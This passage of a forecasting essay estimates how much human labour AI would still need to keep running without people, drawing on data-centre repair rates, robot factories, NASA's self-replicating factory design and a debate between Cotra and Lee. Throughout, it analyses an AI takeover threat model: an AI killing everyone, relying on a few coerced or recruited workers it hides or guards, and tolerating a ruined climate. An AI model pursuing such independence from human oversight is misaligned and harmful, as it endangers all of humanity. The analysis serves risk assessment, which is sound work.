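The amount of this work depends heavily on the failure rate. A typical AI server contains eight GPUs, so a thousand servers contain 8,000. At the rate recorded on the Titan supercomputer, a little over 4% a year, about 340 of those would fail in a year, or nearly one a day. At the rate of 2–5% a month reported for IBM's AI clusters, there would be 160 to 400 failures every month.

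A large site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 12 failures a day at Titan's rate and 65 to 165 at IBM's. If each failure took a technician an hour, the site would need two people at Titan's rate and about eight to 21 at IBM's. That is a small staff for a building that might do the work of many thousands of AI workers, although the estimate leaves out cables, fans, pumps and the power supply.

The operator could also leave failed GPUs in place and send their work elsewhere. At Titan's failure rate, the site would lose only about 4% of its capacity in a year, which is one reason companies have been able to try sealing servers away from people. This doesn't work for equipment that many servers share. If a cooling pump or transformer and its backup both fail, a whole hall may have to shut down even if its chips still work. A machine operator short of robots would do best to use them on shared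 equipment such as pumps first and leave failed chips unrepaired.

Robots have long handled parts of data centres where the hardware suited them. Tape libraries, which store archives on magnetic cartridges, have used robot arms since the 1980s to move cartridges from their slots to drives. This is simple because the cartridges are all the same shape and the slots are in fixed positions. An AI server is much harder for a robot to handle. It may weigh more than a person, and a technician may have to disconnect power cables, fragile optical fibres and hoses full of coolant before pulling it out. Companies could design servers that slide out and reconnect by themselves, much as Rio Tinto redesigned its bucketwheel, but they have less reason to while two people can keep up with the failures.

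Repair may lag behind other work in automation because automating it saves less money. A mine that replaces a hundred drivers with four controllers saves a lot of wages with one kind of software. A data centre has only a few technicians, but replacing them would take a robot able to do dozens of different jobs, each of them rare. AI companies are short of chips and electricity, and technicians' wages are a minor cost by comparison. Companies could therefore keep a small human workforce for years after robots became good enough to replace it, and an AI that killed everyone during that time would lose the workers who still did its repairs.

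### Running, repairing and building

| Industry | What runs with nobody on site | What people still do on site | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Many peaking gas plants and dams, most substations | Repair, reactor refuelling, line work after storms, construction | Drones and robot arms do some line work |
| Mining and freight | Haul trucks, drills and ore trains, with controllers far away | Maintenance, most digging and loading, recovery of broken vehicles | Driverless trucks roughly quadrupled in the four years to 2024 and have kept spreading |
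| Data centres | Computing, restarts, adjustment of cooling | Replacing servers, cables, pumps and electrical equipment | Software routes work around more faults, but technicians still swap most parts |

Evidence from all three industries, and from the chip factories, supports the claim that companies automate operation before maintenance. This is partly because running a plant usually means sending signals to equipment that already has motors and switches, while repairing it means reaching into places designed for human hands.

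There is less evidence that maintenance will be automated before construction. Solar and wind farms take far more work to build than to run, but a job that needs many workers isn't necessarily hard to automate, and none of these industries has automated enough of its maintenance to allow a fair comparison. Construction also includes making the panels, turbines and trucks in factories, which can be highly automated, like the machine-tool plant in Shenyang. Crews then assemble the equipment on a site that is different each time. Manufacturing accounts for only 86 of the 258 person-years of direct work needed for the 50-megawatt solar farm, and the rest is construction on site.

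Automation may spread from repetitive work in controlled places to varied work in uncontrolled ones. If so, making a new pump in a factory would be easier for machines than repairing an old one in a flooded basement. They could avoid many such repairs by replacing whole units and taking the broken ones back to a workshop, but they would use more material and need to keep more spares.

The usual order of automation, which is operation, then repair, then construction, would suit machines that were trying to outlive people. A power grid needs attention within seconds or hours, and pumps and vehicles within days or months, but a wind farm doesn't need replacing for about 25 years. Machines that could already run and repair everything would have decades to learn to build, provided they had enough spare parts to last that long. If they wanted to grow, they would have to start building at once.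 As of late 2026, companies have automated much of the work of operation but little of the repair, so their machines would face a first serious shortage of labour within days, when repairs came due.

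## Robots that build robots: the UBTech factory and NASA's lunar design

Robots that repaired power lines and pumps would wear out too, so a machine economy would also have to make robots. In September 2026 the Chinese robot maker UBTech opened a factory that it advertises with the phrase "robots build robots". NASA's 1980 summer study had designed a factory for the Moon that would have mined its materials from the lunar soil and built a complete copy of itself. NASA never built it, but the design provides a way to estimate how far the UBTech plant is from operating without people.

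### What the robots do in Liuzhou

UBTech started production in Liuzhou, in southern China's Guangxi region, on 12 September. The 14,000-square-metre plant makes the company's Walker S and Cruzr industrial humanoids. It is designed to finish a robot every ten minutes, and UBTech says it can make more than 10,000 a year. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) repeats the company's claim to be first at this scale. But *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes* (CnTechPost, 2026) describes a production line in Guangdong that opened in March with the same yearly capacity.

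Building ten thousand robots at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, so the yearly figure fits a plant that works one shift on ordinary working days. Running around the clock at the same speed, the plant would make more than 52,000 a year. UBTech may simply not expect to sell that many, but one would also expect a single shift at a factory with human staff.

*One Unit Every 10 Minutes, Robots Building Robots* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the work. UBTech's own Cruzr robots unload pallets, stack boxes, carry parts and feed them to the assembly stations. Their 3D vision lets them handle boxes that have shifted. Final assembly instead uses robot arms that can work safely beside people, power-assisted arms for heavy components, driverless carts, and benches that rotate 360 degrees so that workers or machines can reach every side of the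 robot being built.

Each humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types. An automatic system supplies the right screw, sets the tightening force and records the result. Every finished robot then undergoes more than four hours of tests, so at full speed the factory must test at least 24 robots at once. Driverless forklifts help move robots between assembly, testing and a 65-square-metre warehouse that holds 112 robots.

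Zhang and Liu call the arrangement human–machine collaboration, and Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots"* (2026) also describes robots working alongside human staff. Neither gives the number of people, which would be the best single measure of how much the robots do. UBTech's slogan is true in a limited sense, since humanoids carry the parts that people and more specialised machines use to build more humanoids.

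### Where the parts come from

In *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, Cao (2026) describes a production chain of partial assembly, final assembly, testing and storage. None of these steps produces motors, gears, batteries or chips.

Takeshi Yamaya (2026), a journalist writing in a quarterly of the Japanese bank Mizuho, examined UBTech's supply chain some months before the plant opened. Chinese suppliers make the motors to UBTech's specifications, on production lines reserved for the company. The custom parts have made the joints 15% smaller and lighter, and the motors cost about a third of what foreign competitors charge. UBTech relies on a single supplier for some core motors and joints. It buys standard screws, electrical connectors and sensors.

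Humanoid Guide's *Ubtech humanoid revenue jumps 2200% in 2025* reports that UBTech has since bought 29.99% of Fenglong Electric, which makes servo motors, the precisely controlled motors that move a robot's joints. This gives UBTech more say over its motor supply, but people still have to make the motors.

Some of the electronics come from the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. According to *UBTech*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Texas Instruments has also bought Walker S2 robots for its chip plants. In principle, these robots could help make the chips that go into more robots. For now, MERICS describes UBTech's partnerships with large companies as pilots and tests of the concept.

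### Humanoids in late 2026

The humanoid robot industry is growing fast. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in East Money's *Global humanoid robot shipments top 16,000 in Q3* (2026). China, which makes about 90% of the world's humanoids, produced 12,800 in all of 2025, MERICS reports. China also made 556,000 industrial robots that year, most of them fixed machines that do one job.

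*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. They probably differ partly because the trackers disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Gasgoo reports that UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in those six months, of which only 921 were full-size. Counterpoint counted about a thousand from UBTech, so it evidently left out most of the small ones.

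PrimeBOT, another Chinese maker, raised its assembly capacity from 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). Worldwide shipments averaged about 174 a day in the third quarter. PrimeBOT finished its 10,000th robot two weeks after its 5,000th, or about 360 a day, so either its output has risen further or one of the figures is inexact. A company can expand assembly this quickly while other factories supply the parts. A factory that had to make its own motors and chips would have to expand that production too.

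Much of this output doesn't go to factories. Yang (2026), in *Global Humanoid Shipments Up Nearly 300% in First Half of 2026*, reports that more than 60% of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, education, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. UBTech, which sells mainly to industry, expects to ship 5,000 Walker S robots in 2026, half of what the Liuzhou plant could make in a year.

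Humanoid robots in factories mostly move things, and slowly. UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) reports that manufacturers were rushing to order it anyway, for fear of falling behind competitors. UBTech wants it to reach 80% of a person's productivity by 2027.

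At its plant in South Carolina, BMW has tried a humanoid robot made by the American company Figure AI, which moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW vice-president said in August 2026 that such robots were still slower than people but improving quickly. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* also quotes Ben Armstrong of MIT, who thinks humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs.

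Robot makers publish little about how long their machines run between repairs. Figure AI released some data in November 2025 from an earlier job at the BMW plant, where its robots loaded metal parts for welding. Over 11 months they ran for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The forearm failed more often than any other component, because it packs many moving pieces and wires into a small space. The Walker S2 needs a fresh battery every two or three hours, according to Gadget Review's *Chinese Factories Rush to Deploy Half-Speed Robot Workers To Do Human Jobs*. It can change the battery itself, but a person has to change the attachments on its arms for different tasks.

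Slowness alone wouldn't prevent robots from multiplying. If 300 people worked on each shift at Liuzhou, with a robot finished every ten minutes, each robot would take 50 hours of labour. Humanoids working at half the speed of people would need 100 hours, so one that lasted 1,250 hours could assemble 12 others. But humanoids can't yet do most of the assembly at any speed, and the 50 hours leave out the work of making the parts.

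Teaching them more tasks is laborious. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a training centre in Liuzhou with more than 100 humanoids. Human trainers in headsets see through the robots' cameras and use handheld controllers to guide their arms through sorting crates, packing noodles or making coffee. An experienced trainer needs about 50 attempts to get one usable movement, and a novice needs 300. The head of a Chinese robotics company complained that much of what the public sees robots do is "dancing disguised as working".

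### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who once headed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks this kind of training will not produce skilled hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that humanoid companies mostly train their robots on videos of people working, or on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. These show what a task looks like and how the hands move, but leave out most of what the hands feel.

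People depend heavily on that missing information. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors that let a person feel when an object is starting to slip or how hard it is pressing on each finger. Brooks cites an experiment in which researchers numbed a woman's fingertips and asked her to light a match. She took about four times as long as she had with normal feeling.

Brooks also argues from the history of machine learning. Systems that recognise speech or images learned from enormous amounts of data, but only after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture sound and pictures and which details to keep. Touch has no comparable body of work behind it, and Brooks thinks more data of the wrong kind won't make up for that.

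The match experiment can also support the opposite conclusion, because the woman did light the match. Surgeons have performed delicate operations for years with robots that gave them a magnified picture and almost no sense of touch. Sight can evidently replace much of the sense of touch, though the work is slower, and machines with no competitors left could work slowly. But sight helps much less where the hand blocks the view, as it often does inside a pump or a gearbox.

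Some companies have responded by adding touch. In October 2025, Figure AI announced a robot whose fingertips can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a few paper clips. This weakens Brooks's prediction because it removes one of the gaps he describes, but it also suggests that he was right about the importance of touch. The robot still has to learn what the signals from its fingertips mean.

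HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that AIR, a remotely steerable humanoid from the Swiss start-up Embodied AI, passed benchmarks of 98% reliability in factories in November 2026. In December the index reported a 99.9% success rate for another company, RoboForce. Building a robot requires such high rates because it involves many steps. If a machine placed each of a Walker's 2,000 screws correctly 98% of the time, about 40 would be wrong. At 99.9%, about two would be wrong and only about one robot in seven would have no mistakes (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14), so the machine would still need to notice and correct its errors.

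UBTech's screw system avoids much of the problem Brooks describes. It measures the tightening force directly, so it needs no general sense of touch. A factory can use a specialised system like this for a job it repeats 2,000 times per robot. A robot repairing an unfamiliar machine would need either better hands or a specialised tool for every job, and those tools would also need repair.

### NASA's lunar factory

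NASA's study team designed its factory for a place with no suppliers. Rockets would land about 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon as a "seed" for the factory. Small transmitters would go up first so that the robots could find their way. Robots would melt lunar soil with concentrated sunlight and let it harden into rock slabs to give the factory a level floor.

Mining robots would then scoop up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate it into metals, glass and other materials. Machines in the next section would cast and cut these into parts, and assembly robots would put the parts together. Mobile robots would make repairs, a central computer would direct everything, and a canopy of solar cells would supply the power.

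The seed would take about a year to produce its own mass in new equipment. The team considered one version that would build a separate copy of the whole factory and another that would expand on the same site before making goods for people. If every factory copied itself once a year, 100 tonnes would become about 102,000 tonnes after ten years (100 × 2¹⁰).

The team eventually aimed for complete closure but expected early versions to fall short. It cited 90–96% closure for space factories that did not have to copy themselves. At that level, each new 100-tonne factory would need 4–10 tonnes of parts from Earth.

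### The arithmetic of closure

Let *c* be a production system's closure by mass. To build machines with a total mass *M*, it needs imports of *M*(1 − *c*). If its stock of imported parts has a mass *I* and nobody sends any more, then *M*(1 − *c*) cannot exceed *I*. The most it can build is therefore

*M* = *I* / (1 − *c*).

With four tonnes of imported parts and 96% closure, it can build 4 / 0.04 = 100 tonnes of machines, enough for one copy of NASA's seed. The result changes steeply as closure approaches 100%:

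| Closure by mass | Machines that four tonnes of imported parts allow |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 tonnes |
| 70% | 13 tonnes |
| 90% | 40 tonnes |
| 96% | 100 tonnes |
| 99% | 400 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 4,000 tonnes |
| 100% | No limit from imports |

Raising the share that the system makes itself from 0% to 90% multiplies the output by ten, and raising it from 90% to 99% does so again. Each further tenfold increase requires the system to make nine-tenths of the parts it still imports, which are usually the hardest to make.

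Fast growth doesn't remove the limit. At 96% closure, NASA's factory would need four tonnes from Earth in its first year, eight in its second and 2,048 in its tenth. The ten-year total would be about 4,100 tonnes. If the shipments stopped, machines that multiplied faster would use up their stock sooner.

The machines could make the stock last longer, though not indefinitely, by reusing imported parts from worn-out machines. If half of those parts still worked each time, four tonnes would be as useful as 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 tonnes, and the machines could build 200 tonnes in all. Chips may be well suited to reuse, since a robot's joints could fail long before its processor does.

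### The last few per cent

The formula treats all imported parts as interchangeable, but in practice the part that runs out first sets the limit.

Suppose a 70-kilogram robot contains one kilogram of electronics, and a machine economy can make everything else. The economy's closure by mass is then 98.6%. With four tonnes of salvaged electronics, it could build 4,000 robots before production stopped. To make the remaining 1.4% itself, it would need the whole chip supply chain, which could easily require more equipment than making the other 98.6%.

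Machines on Earth would have a great advantage over NASA's because they could salvage discarded electronics. People threw away about 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic equipment in 2022, according to the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* (2024). If a thousandth of that consisted of electronics that a robot could use, it would be enough for 62 million robots at a kilogram each. For some decades, then, motors, gears and bearings could run short before chips, because they are heavier and wear out faster. Once the salvaged electronics had failed, the machines would have to make new ones to continue.

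A stock this large is useful only if the machines can find the right pieces. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, Freitas and Merkle (2004) propose a measure of how hard that would be. They divide a part's share of the available material by its share of the finished machine. If a part makes up 1% of the material and 10% of the machine, the ratio is 0.1, and the machines would have to sort through ten times their own volume to get enough of it. If usable chips made up 0.01% of the wreckage in a city and 1% of a robot, the ratio would be 0.01, and each tonne of robots would require 100 tonnes of wreckage.

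Freitas and Merkle also ask how disordered the materials are when they reach the machine. At Liuzhou they are very orderly, because finished parts arrive in boxes on pallets. Mining robots on the Moon would face loose soil, and salvage robots would face collapsed shelves and locked doors.

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has tried to change the design so that it doesn't need the imports that are hardest to replace. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), he starts from electric motors and simple electronics, because one can build drills, pumps, mills, printers and vehicles with them. He proposes 3D-printing the motors and replacing chips with vacuum tubes, the glass or ceramic devices that early computers used. Tubes need only a few metals and no chip factory. A conventional computer made of them would be enormous, so Ellery suggests simpler analogue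 circuits that imitate small neural networks.

This might work for the controller of a mining cart, but not for human-level AI, at least in any form resembling today's. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and if a ten-gram vacuum tube replaced each one, the tubes would weigh 800,000 tonnes. Ellery's approach could bring the closure of robot bodies close to 100%, but the AI that planned their work would still need microchips. A machine economy might save its best chips for the AI and give the robots crude electronics that it could make itself.

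### How far Liuzhou is from closure

Taken alone, the Liuzhou plant has a closure of about 0% by mass, because it assembles parts that other factories make. If each robot weighs about 70 kilograms, the plant's planned output is about 700 tonnes a year, seven times the mass of NASA's seed, and it would have to bring in nearly all of that mass as parts.

The estimate rises if UBTech's suppliers count as part of the system. Yamaya reports an official Chinese claim that domestic companies now make 70% of the parts in humanoids, but it isn't clear whether this refers to mass, number or cost. If it referred to mass and applied to UBTech, four tonnes of foreign parts would be enough to build about 13 tonnes of robots. Counting the rest of Chinese industry, including steelworks, battery plants and chip factories, would bring the estimate closer to 100%.

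But people run all those factories, and even at the Liuzhou plant, robots do only part of the assembly. The next steps would be for robots to do all the final assembly, then make the joints and motors, and then produce the metals, magnets, battery materials and chips.

The robots would also have to copy the factory. Freitas and Merkle describe early self-replicating LEGO robots that worked only because the researchers had placed fixtures around them to help with assembly. They mention a proposal to have robots build their workplace as part of the copying process, as beavers build dams. The humanoids at Liuzhou also depend on equipment they don't make, including rotating benches, screw systems and driverless carts, and on a 14,000-square-metre building they didn't build. A population of robots that could assemble more robots but not replace these things would last only as long as they did.

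## How many people AI still needs: the debate between Cotra and Lee

People still make the motors for UBTech's robots and do part of the assembly in Liuzhou. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long machines will need people to do such work. In June 2026 the magazine Asterisk published a debate between them, moderated by Clara Collier, about when to expect self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep itself running and growing if everyone died.

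Cotra and Lee began with their forecasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could well come sooner. In January, Cotra had written that it might exist within five years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast partly on years of reporting on robots. Around 2020 he visited George Mason University to see delivery robots run by a company called Starship, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but most places still had no such robots. Lee didn't know exactly why, but he guessed that they needed too much engineering and human maintenance for a business with thin margins.

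Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical work together while AI becomes much more intelligent. In her January post she doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back for more than a couple of years once the machines were capable enough. AI companies are already automating their own research, and if a supplier moved too slowly, they could do its work themselves.

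Cotra also gives weight to a route that needs few humanoid robots. Very intelligent AIs might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AIs would probably find something like this, but thinks it might take them decades. This disagreement explains some of the gap between their forecasts.

Similar disagreements have lasted for years. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people who expect slow change point to the past 150 years, when frontier economies grew at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. People who expect fast change point to the past 10,000 years, when growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year. Each camp can also explain away the other's arguments. Those who expect slow change have heard many predictions of a revolution that never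 came, while those who expect fast change know of many supposed bottlenecks that turned out to be minor. Cotra says she leans towards the faster view.

### Brains, bodies and repairs

Before the debate, Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he expects it to lack bodies. Cotra replied that factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, and that the robots are not very useful mainly because their software is bad. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful at once.

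Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands, which lack the sense of touch that Brooks considers essential. Collier suggested that a robot hand might compensate by combining pressure sensors with infrared, much as self-driving cars add laser sensors and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

One way to test whether a robot is limited by its software or its hardware is to have a person control it remotely. If the person can do the job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the software is the problem. The remotely controlled robots that Byrnes mentioned can cook a meal even though they have no fingers, which supports Cotra's view for housework. But nobody has shown that a person could rebuild a gearbox with one. Cotra also suggested asking whether anybody could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so,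 the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows.

Lee conceded that very cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He held more firmly to his objection about reliability and repair. He described a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A human body, by contrast, can work for decades and heal a cut finger by itself.

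The amount of repair work also affects how many people the machines need. Suppose there are 100 million robots and each takes one person a day to repair. If each robot breaks down every week, repairs will occupy 20 million people working five days a week. If each breaks down once a year, about 385,000 people can do the work. Robots that could repair one another would need no people for this, but they would spend part of their working time on repairs.

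### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand production. He said that for most tasks, a simpler robot is already cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90% of the work, as long as somebody sets a box of parts beside it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to also take over the work left to people.

Expansion can cancel the labor savings from automation. If an industry with 20 million workers automates 99% of every job, 200,000 people can produce the same output. If the industry then grows a hundredfold, its machines will depend on 20 million people again, even though each unit of output takes far less human work than before.

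As a milestone short of complete self-sufficiency, Cotra imagined an AI population maintained by a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. They would wear head cameras, and the AI would instruct them through earpieces, so none of them would need to know how a chip factory works. Lee thought something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace everybody, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. He pointed out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

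Cotra explained that she had meant thousands of people alongside millions of robots, with the people handling whatever the robots couldn't. Lee still thought that was too few. People mine, cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. These jobs are scattered, so the same few people can't do them all. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee didn't know whether the number of people needed would be in the millions, the tens of millions or the hundreds of millions.

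His point about geography is a good one, but how much it matters depends on how long each job can wait. Suppose the machines' supply chain has 100,000 sites. If every site must have a person present day and night, each needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or 420,000 people in all, even if each person does only a few minutes' work a day. If one person can visit five sites a week, 20,000 people are enough. Designing equipment that can wait for a visitor could therefore reduce the number of people needed as much as a better robot would.

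Lee's list also covers the whole of a modern civilisation, and machines would have no use for much of what people produce. Collier raised the opposite difficulty, that chips and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy.

Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs, and Lee didn't dispute it. Supplying data centres with 50 gigawatts would take 31,000 to 113,000 people, at roughly 620 to 2,260 per gigawatt, including those who produce the fuel and replace the plants. TSMC and ASML together employ about 128,000 more, which brings the total to less than 250,000. If Cotra's guess is right, nearly everyone else must be making materials, parts and tools, transporting them, or supplying the workers with food, housing and everything else they need.

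The number of people AIs need could therefore fall faster than jobs disappear from fabs and power plants. When a machine replaces a miner, the AIs also stop depending on the people who fed and housed that miner. But they will need some farms and clinics for as long as they need any miners.

### Why the number matters before it reaches zero

Cotra said it "really matters" for judging the risk of a takeover whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of people who were coerced or willingly changed sides could be enough.

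At $200,000 a year each, 5,000 workers would cost $1 billion a year, which a large company could pay, while 20 million would cost $4 trillion. Five thousand people are also fewer than one in a million of the world's population, so an AI might find that many volunteers, and it could hide or guard them. But 20 million workers spread across the world could refuse to work, and some would surely tell others what was happening.

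The dependence objection therefore weakens as AI needs fewer people. An AI that needs tens of millions of people has a reason to keep them alive, along with the farms and towns that support them, but if it needs only 5,000, it has no such reason to spare anyone else. If the AI supplies the expertise and people do only manual work, it doesn't need to keep the specialists either.

The number of people machines still need also limits how hostile to life they could let the Earth become. Workers at thousands of mines, power lines and factories would need breathable air and food. But a few thousand people could live in sealed buildings with stored food and go out in protective suits, though this would be awkward if their jobs were as scattered as Lee describes. Machines might therefore be able to tolerate a ruined climate some time before they became self-sufficient.

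It might be hard to tell when AI no longer needed anyone. In a note to her January post, Cotra predicted an ambiguous period in which many robots are working, AIs do most of the research, and people still do scattered tasks. Nobody would know for certain whether those people were essential unless they stopped working.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In April 2026 Cotra divided the path to full automation into three stages. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

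Suppose a mine produces 100 tonnes a day. If the machines still produced five tonnes after everybody left, the mine would have reached adequacy. If it produced 30 tonnes without people but only ten without AIs, it would have reached parity. Those losses of 70% and 90% add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. If the mine produced 102 tonnes without people, it would have reached supremacy. Planned Obsolescence gives chess as an example of supremacy. A person working with a chess program can still draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but the person contributes nothing.

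Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, the factories that equip them, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. This gives six milestones.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | Before mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | By about early 2031 | After mid-2032 |

The two parity dates are Cotra's medians as Ryan Greenblatt reports them in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). For research, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years of when she wrote, and supremacy within a year of parity. The other two production entries follow from the order of the stages, since adequacy has to come before parity and supremacy after it.

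Greenblatt's own medians are later, at early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also covers winning wars. Greenblatt warns that the gap between two such medians is longer than the likely wait between the milestones. Each milestone has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median further out.

The step from research to production is the boldest part of Cotra's timetable. At research parity, she writes, there would in effect be millions of AI researchers instead of today's thousands of human ones. She expects the AIs they develop to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots, from far less data than current systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots. If AIs still needed an experienced trainer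 to make 50 attempts for each usable movement, as the humanoids in Liuzhou do, a million AI researchers wouldn't bring production adequacy much closer.

These dates are also earlier than the forecast Cotra gave in the debate. A sector must pass adequacy, which is close to self-sufficiency, before it reaches production parity. If production parity has an even chance of arriving by mid-2032, self-sufficient AI should have at least an even chance by about the same time. But in June she put the chance at 50% within ten years, or by 2036. She may have been allowing for industries outside the AI supply chain that the supply chain turns out to need, or giving a rounder and more cautious number.

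Cotra thinks AIs would become self-sufficient well before they reached production supremacy. At production supremacy, involving people would hinder any goal with a measurable physical result, from mining ore to terraforming a planet. Every country would rely on an automated military, and AIs could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

### Robots that double every year

Cotra asked Lee to imagine that everyone agreed some robot body was as good as a human one and that production was doubling every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Shouldn't they then extrapolate that growth, as people do with solar panels and batteries? Lee accepted that manufacturing growth and falling costs become quite predictable once they are under way, but he denied that they were under way for robots that could replace people.

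The calculation is easy to repeat with current figures. AI Prophecy Index, a website that scores public predictions about AI, cites a forecast of about 50,000 humanoids for 2026. That fits Counterpoint's count of 38,000 by the end of September, with 16,000 of them in the last three months. If production doubles every year, the total made after *n* years of production is

50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1).

Ten years of production, through 2035, give a total of 51 million robots. An eleventh year brings the total to 102 million, so it passes 100 million in 2036, about ten years from now, and a billion in 2040.

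The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Robots made in 2036 | Total made, 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 205 million | 363 million |
| 1 year | 51 million | 102 million |
| 2 years | 1.6 million | 5.3 million |
| 8 years | 119,000 | 880,000 |

The first and last rows use rates for real robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that production has been doubling every ten months for four-legged robots and about every eight years for robot arms. Production of humanoids doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, when it reached 16,000, but at that rate factories would make about 67 billion of them in 2036.

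Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid trend either, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They have more confidence in the trend for four-legged robots, which customers buy for inspection and security work. Their doubts about humanoids support Lee's view that a trend in useful humanoids hasn't started. Sales for research or marketing are poor evidence that humanoids will soon maintain power lines, whereas rising sales of solar panels help forecast electricity production because every panel already produces electricity.

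Lee also pointed out that a trend in production doesn't predict when robots will become easy to repair. A motor in the elbow might wear out after a week, and the robot would have to go back to the factory. If robots had to be scrapped after a week, the 51 million made in 2036 would leave only about a million working at any time. He compared the problem to the one Waymo faced. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

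Factory capacity is a weaker objection to yearly doubling, at least for a few years. Doubling would mean 800,000 humanoids in 2030. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible, if robots become so useful in late 2027 that demand is almost unlimited. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world currently makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, but suppliers could expand production, since reducers don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision. Continued doubling would mean 51 million robots in 2036, which would take about a hundred times today's output of reducers.

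Those factories would need people too. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. At the same ratio, 51 million would take roughly 200,000 to 600,000 people, not counting those who make the parts. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots building robots, which could reduce these numbers once there were enough capable robots.

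Lee disagrees with Cotra less than his 50-year median suggests. He thinks going from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. If today's best humanoid were that prototype, the first 100 million could arrive between 2036 and 2046. Most of the 50 years must therefore be time spent waiting for the prototype.

Cotra's dates may also leave too little time to build enough robots. Yearly doubling from 50,000 would produce just under 5 million humanoids by mid-2032, when she expects production parity, and some of those would have worn out. That could be enough if an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies, as she said in the debate. If the civilisation needs 100 million, it would be far too few unless drones, driverless trucks and factory arms do most of the physical work.

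### What has happened since June

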